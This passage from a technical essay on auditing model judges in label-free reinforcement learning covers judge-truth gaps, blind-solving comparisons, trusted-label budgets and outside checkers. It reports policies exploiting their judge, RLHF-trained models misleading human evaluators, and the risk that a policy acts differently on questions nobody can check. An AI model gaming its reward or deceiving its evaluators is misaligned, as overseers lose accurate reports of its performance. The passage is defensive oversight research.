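$$1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

where G is the number of responses, r_i is the reward used in training, and r̃_i is the reward that the policy's own scoring rule would give. With ordinary majority voting these are the same number, so the measure equals 1 both before and after a collapse. It describes how far the policy controls its own reward, and a high value is compatible with accurate or inaccurate labels.

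Tan and colleagues tested this control on a synthetic arithmetic dataset, where they could set the amount and kind of error in the rewards. Tying the reward more closely to the policy's own predictions improved the final result when the majority answer was right, but strengthened updates in the wrong direction when the majority answer was wrong. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

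Wilson and colleagues measured whether label errors share a direction. This also requires correct labels, because the calculation starts from the update those labels would have produced.

### Comparing ordinary judging with blind solving

The most promising label-free comparison uses the same model twice, once as an ordinary judge and once as a blind solver. If p is the policy's unknown accuracy, the difference between the two acceptance rates is

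$$A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{blind}} = (A_{\text{ordinary}} - p) - (A_{\text{blind}} - p)$$

The first bracket is the ordinary judge's judge-truth gap, and the second is the blind solver's. When the blind solver's gap is close to zero, the difference between the two is a good estimate of the ordinary judge's gap, even though p is unknown.

The Qwen experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* met this condition. After training, the ordinary judge accepted 94% of answers. Based on its published error rates, the blind solver would have accepted about 20%, almost exactly the policy's accuracy. In a separate experiment that used blind solving as the reward for a Gemma policy, the solver accepted 17.5% of answers on the full test set after training, and the policy's accuracy was 17.7%.

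The comparison fails if the solver is too weak. Suppose the policy is right on 80% of questions and the ordinary judge accepts 82% of its answers. If the solver solves only 30% of the questions that the policy gets right, it accepts about 24% of the answers. The 58-point difference looks like severe drift, when the judge's acceptance rate is only 2 points above the policy's true accuracy.

Shared mistakes cause the opposite failure. If the policy and the solver give the same wrong answer to 20% of questions and are both right on the rest, blind solving accepts every answer. An ordinary judge that also accepts every answer has an acceptance rate 20 points above the policy's true accuracy, but comparing the judge with blind solving shows no difference. A frozen solver at least cannot change along with the policy, so a growing difference is easier to interpret.

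*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also uses the limit on an independent solver's false-positive rate to test formally whether the candidate answer has influenced a judge. The judge instructed to recompute the answer exceeded this limit. If it followed that instruction, the excess implies that the candidate passed at least 1.2 bits of information to the judge's supposedly independent answer. The paper describes the test as using only the judge's own solving accuracy, but measuring that accuracy or the false-positive rate requires reference answers, so only the comparison of acceptance rates can be made without labels.

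### Outside information without human labels

A detector that uses no human labels can still use information from outside the model. A unit test runs a program and checks its output. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. A numerical check on an integral evaluates it at several points. The results of these checks depend on whether the answer is right, so they can reveal drift that can't be detected from the model's responses and verdicts alone.

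Ordinary text can supply such information too. He and colleagues describe methods that hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it. People wrote the document, but nobody had to label the model's responses.

He and colleagues' own experiment shows how a program can reveal drift without human labels. They trained two Qwen3 base models on about 4,000 problems from the number game Countdown. Each model judged its own expressions, and a program separately checked whether they were correct. Around step 200, the models' judgements became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the judge. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

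He et al. argue that such checks stay equally reliable as the policy improves. The checking procedure does, but it may not test every requirement of the task. A Countdown checker that tests only the total would accept an expression that breaks the rules by using the same number twice, and a better policy might find this loophole sooner. A proof checker can verify the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

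A simulator adds information only if its rules or data come from outside the policy. If a language model simulates the environment, its predictions may contain the same mistakes that the policy makes. Records of real interactions reduce this problem for the situations they cover.

### What a small trusted sample costs

When no program can check the answers, a modest number of trusted labels may be enough. For a random sample, the number needed to estimate accuracy p to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, is about

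$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

The gap between acceptance and accuracy needs a slightly different calculation. For each response, the trainer subtracts 1 if it is correct and adds 1 if the judge accepts it. The variance of the result is the judge's total error rate minus the square of the gap. These formulas give the following approximate costs:

| Purpose | Trusted labels |
|---|---|
| Accuracy near 80%, to within 10 points | 62 |
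| Accuracy near 50%, to within 5 points | 385 |
| A judge-truth gap of 74 points, to within 16 points | 30 |
| A gap that grows from 9 to 15 points | At least 224 at each checkpoint |
| A false-positive rate below 1% | About 300 wrong answers, with none accepted |

Severe drift can therefore be detected with few labels. Thirty would have exposed the inflation in the Qwen experiment, while detecting the early divergence that Wilson and colleagues saw would have taken several hundred. Even 224 labels would be only just enough to rule out no change, and responses to the same prompt are not independent, so a reliable test would need more.

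Showing that a failure is rare takes even more labels. If the policy is right on 80% of questions, a developer must label about 1,500 responses to find 300 wrong ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers, but with a sample of that size, the upper limit on the rate is still 1%.

The sample has to come from the current policy, because old responses do not contain newly learned mistakes. On questions with short answers, new samples add little work because people record the correct answers once, and a program can then grade every checkpoint. Essays and proofs need new judgements at each checkpoint.

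Repeated checking also produces false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer who uses the audit to choose the best checkpoint should keep a second labelled set for the final evaluation, since the chosen checkpoint may have scored well on the first set by chance.

### How much a model judge can save

A developer can combine a few trusted labels with many verdicts from a judge. The trusted labels show how far the verdicts differ from the truth, and the large number of verdicts reduces random error. If verdicts are unlimited, the number of trusted labels needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdict and whether the answer is correct.

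If a policy is 40% accurate and its judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, estimating the policy's accuracy to within 5 points takes 369 trusted labels without the judge and 241 with it. If training raises the share of wrong answers the judge accepts to 95%, the number needed with the judge rises to 366, so the judge saves the fewest labels when its drift is worst.

Even a fairly good judge can reduce the number of human labels needed only to a limited extent. Suppose its verdicts are right as often as the policy's answers, with both accuracies equal to p and above one half. The reduction is largest if all of the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, in which case the number of labels falls by a factor of 2p. Since p cannot exceed 1, such a judge can at most halve the number of labels.

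*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into its estimate of accuracy and allows them to vary between groups of responses. In the simplest version of such a correction, if the judge accepts a fraction A of all answers, t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

$$p = \frac{A-f}{t-f}$$

The rates need to be current. In the example above, suppose f rises from 30% to 65% during training while accuracy stays at 40%. The judge now accepts 75% of answers. A developer who still uses the old rates will calculate an accuracy of 75% and conclude that it has nearly doubled.

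Trusted answers can also help prevent drift. In RLME, including true answers in 1% of the evaluator's prompts largely prevented collapse. But answers used this way influence the policy, so an audit needs separate ones.

### When people cannot label reliably

Random human errors increase the number of labels an audit needs. If people mislabel 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a 10-point change in accuracy looks like a 6-point change, and detecting it takes almost three times as many labels as it would without the errors.

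More human labels do not help if people make the same mistakes as the judge. A persuasive wrong proof may convince most readers, and a larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of how often proofs convince people, rather than how often they are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites earlier work in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators, so a human audit can fail in the same way as the judge.

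One response is to spend more on each label, since an audit might need only 62 labels while training might need hundreds of thousands. If an expert takes a working day to check each proof, the audit would take one person about three months. This is expensive but feasible, provided the expert can find the flaws at all.

A second model could also argue against the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites evidence that weak judges supervise stronger models better when they hear such a debate than when they hear from a single model. A debate exposes a mistake only if the second model can find it and the judge can recognise a valid objection.

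For some tasks, later events show whether an answer was right, as when a forecast comes true or fails, or an experiment confirms or contradicts a prediction. These results can be trustworthy even when nobody could have judged the answer in advance, but they may arrive long after the policy has trained on thousands of similar answers.

Developers can also mix questions with known answers into the ones that people cannot judge. If accuracy falls on the known questions while the judge's acceptance rate stays high, they have good reason to stop training. If accuracy does not fall, they still have to assume that the policy and judge behave similarly on both kinds of question. That assumption is weakest for the tasks where this check is most needed, because questions with known answers are usually easier, and a policy may learn to behave differently on questions that nobody can check.
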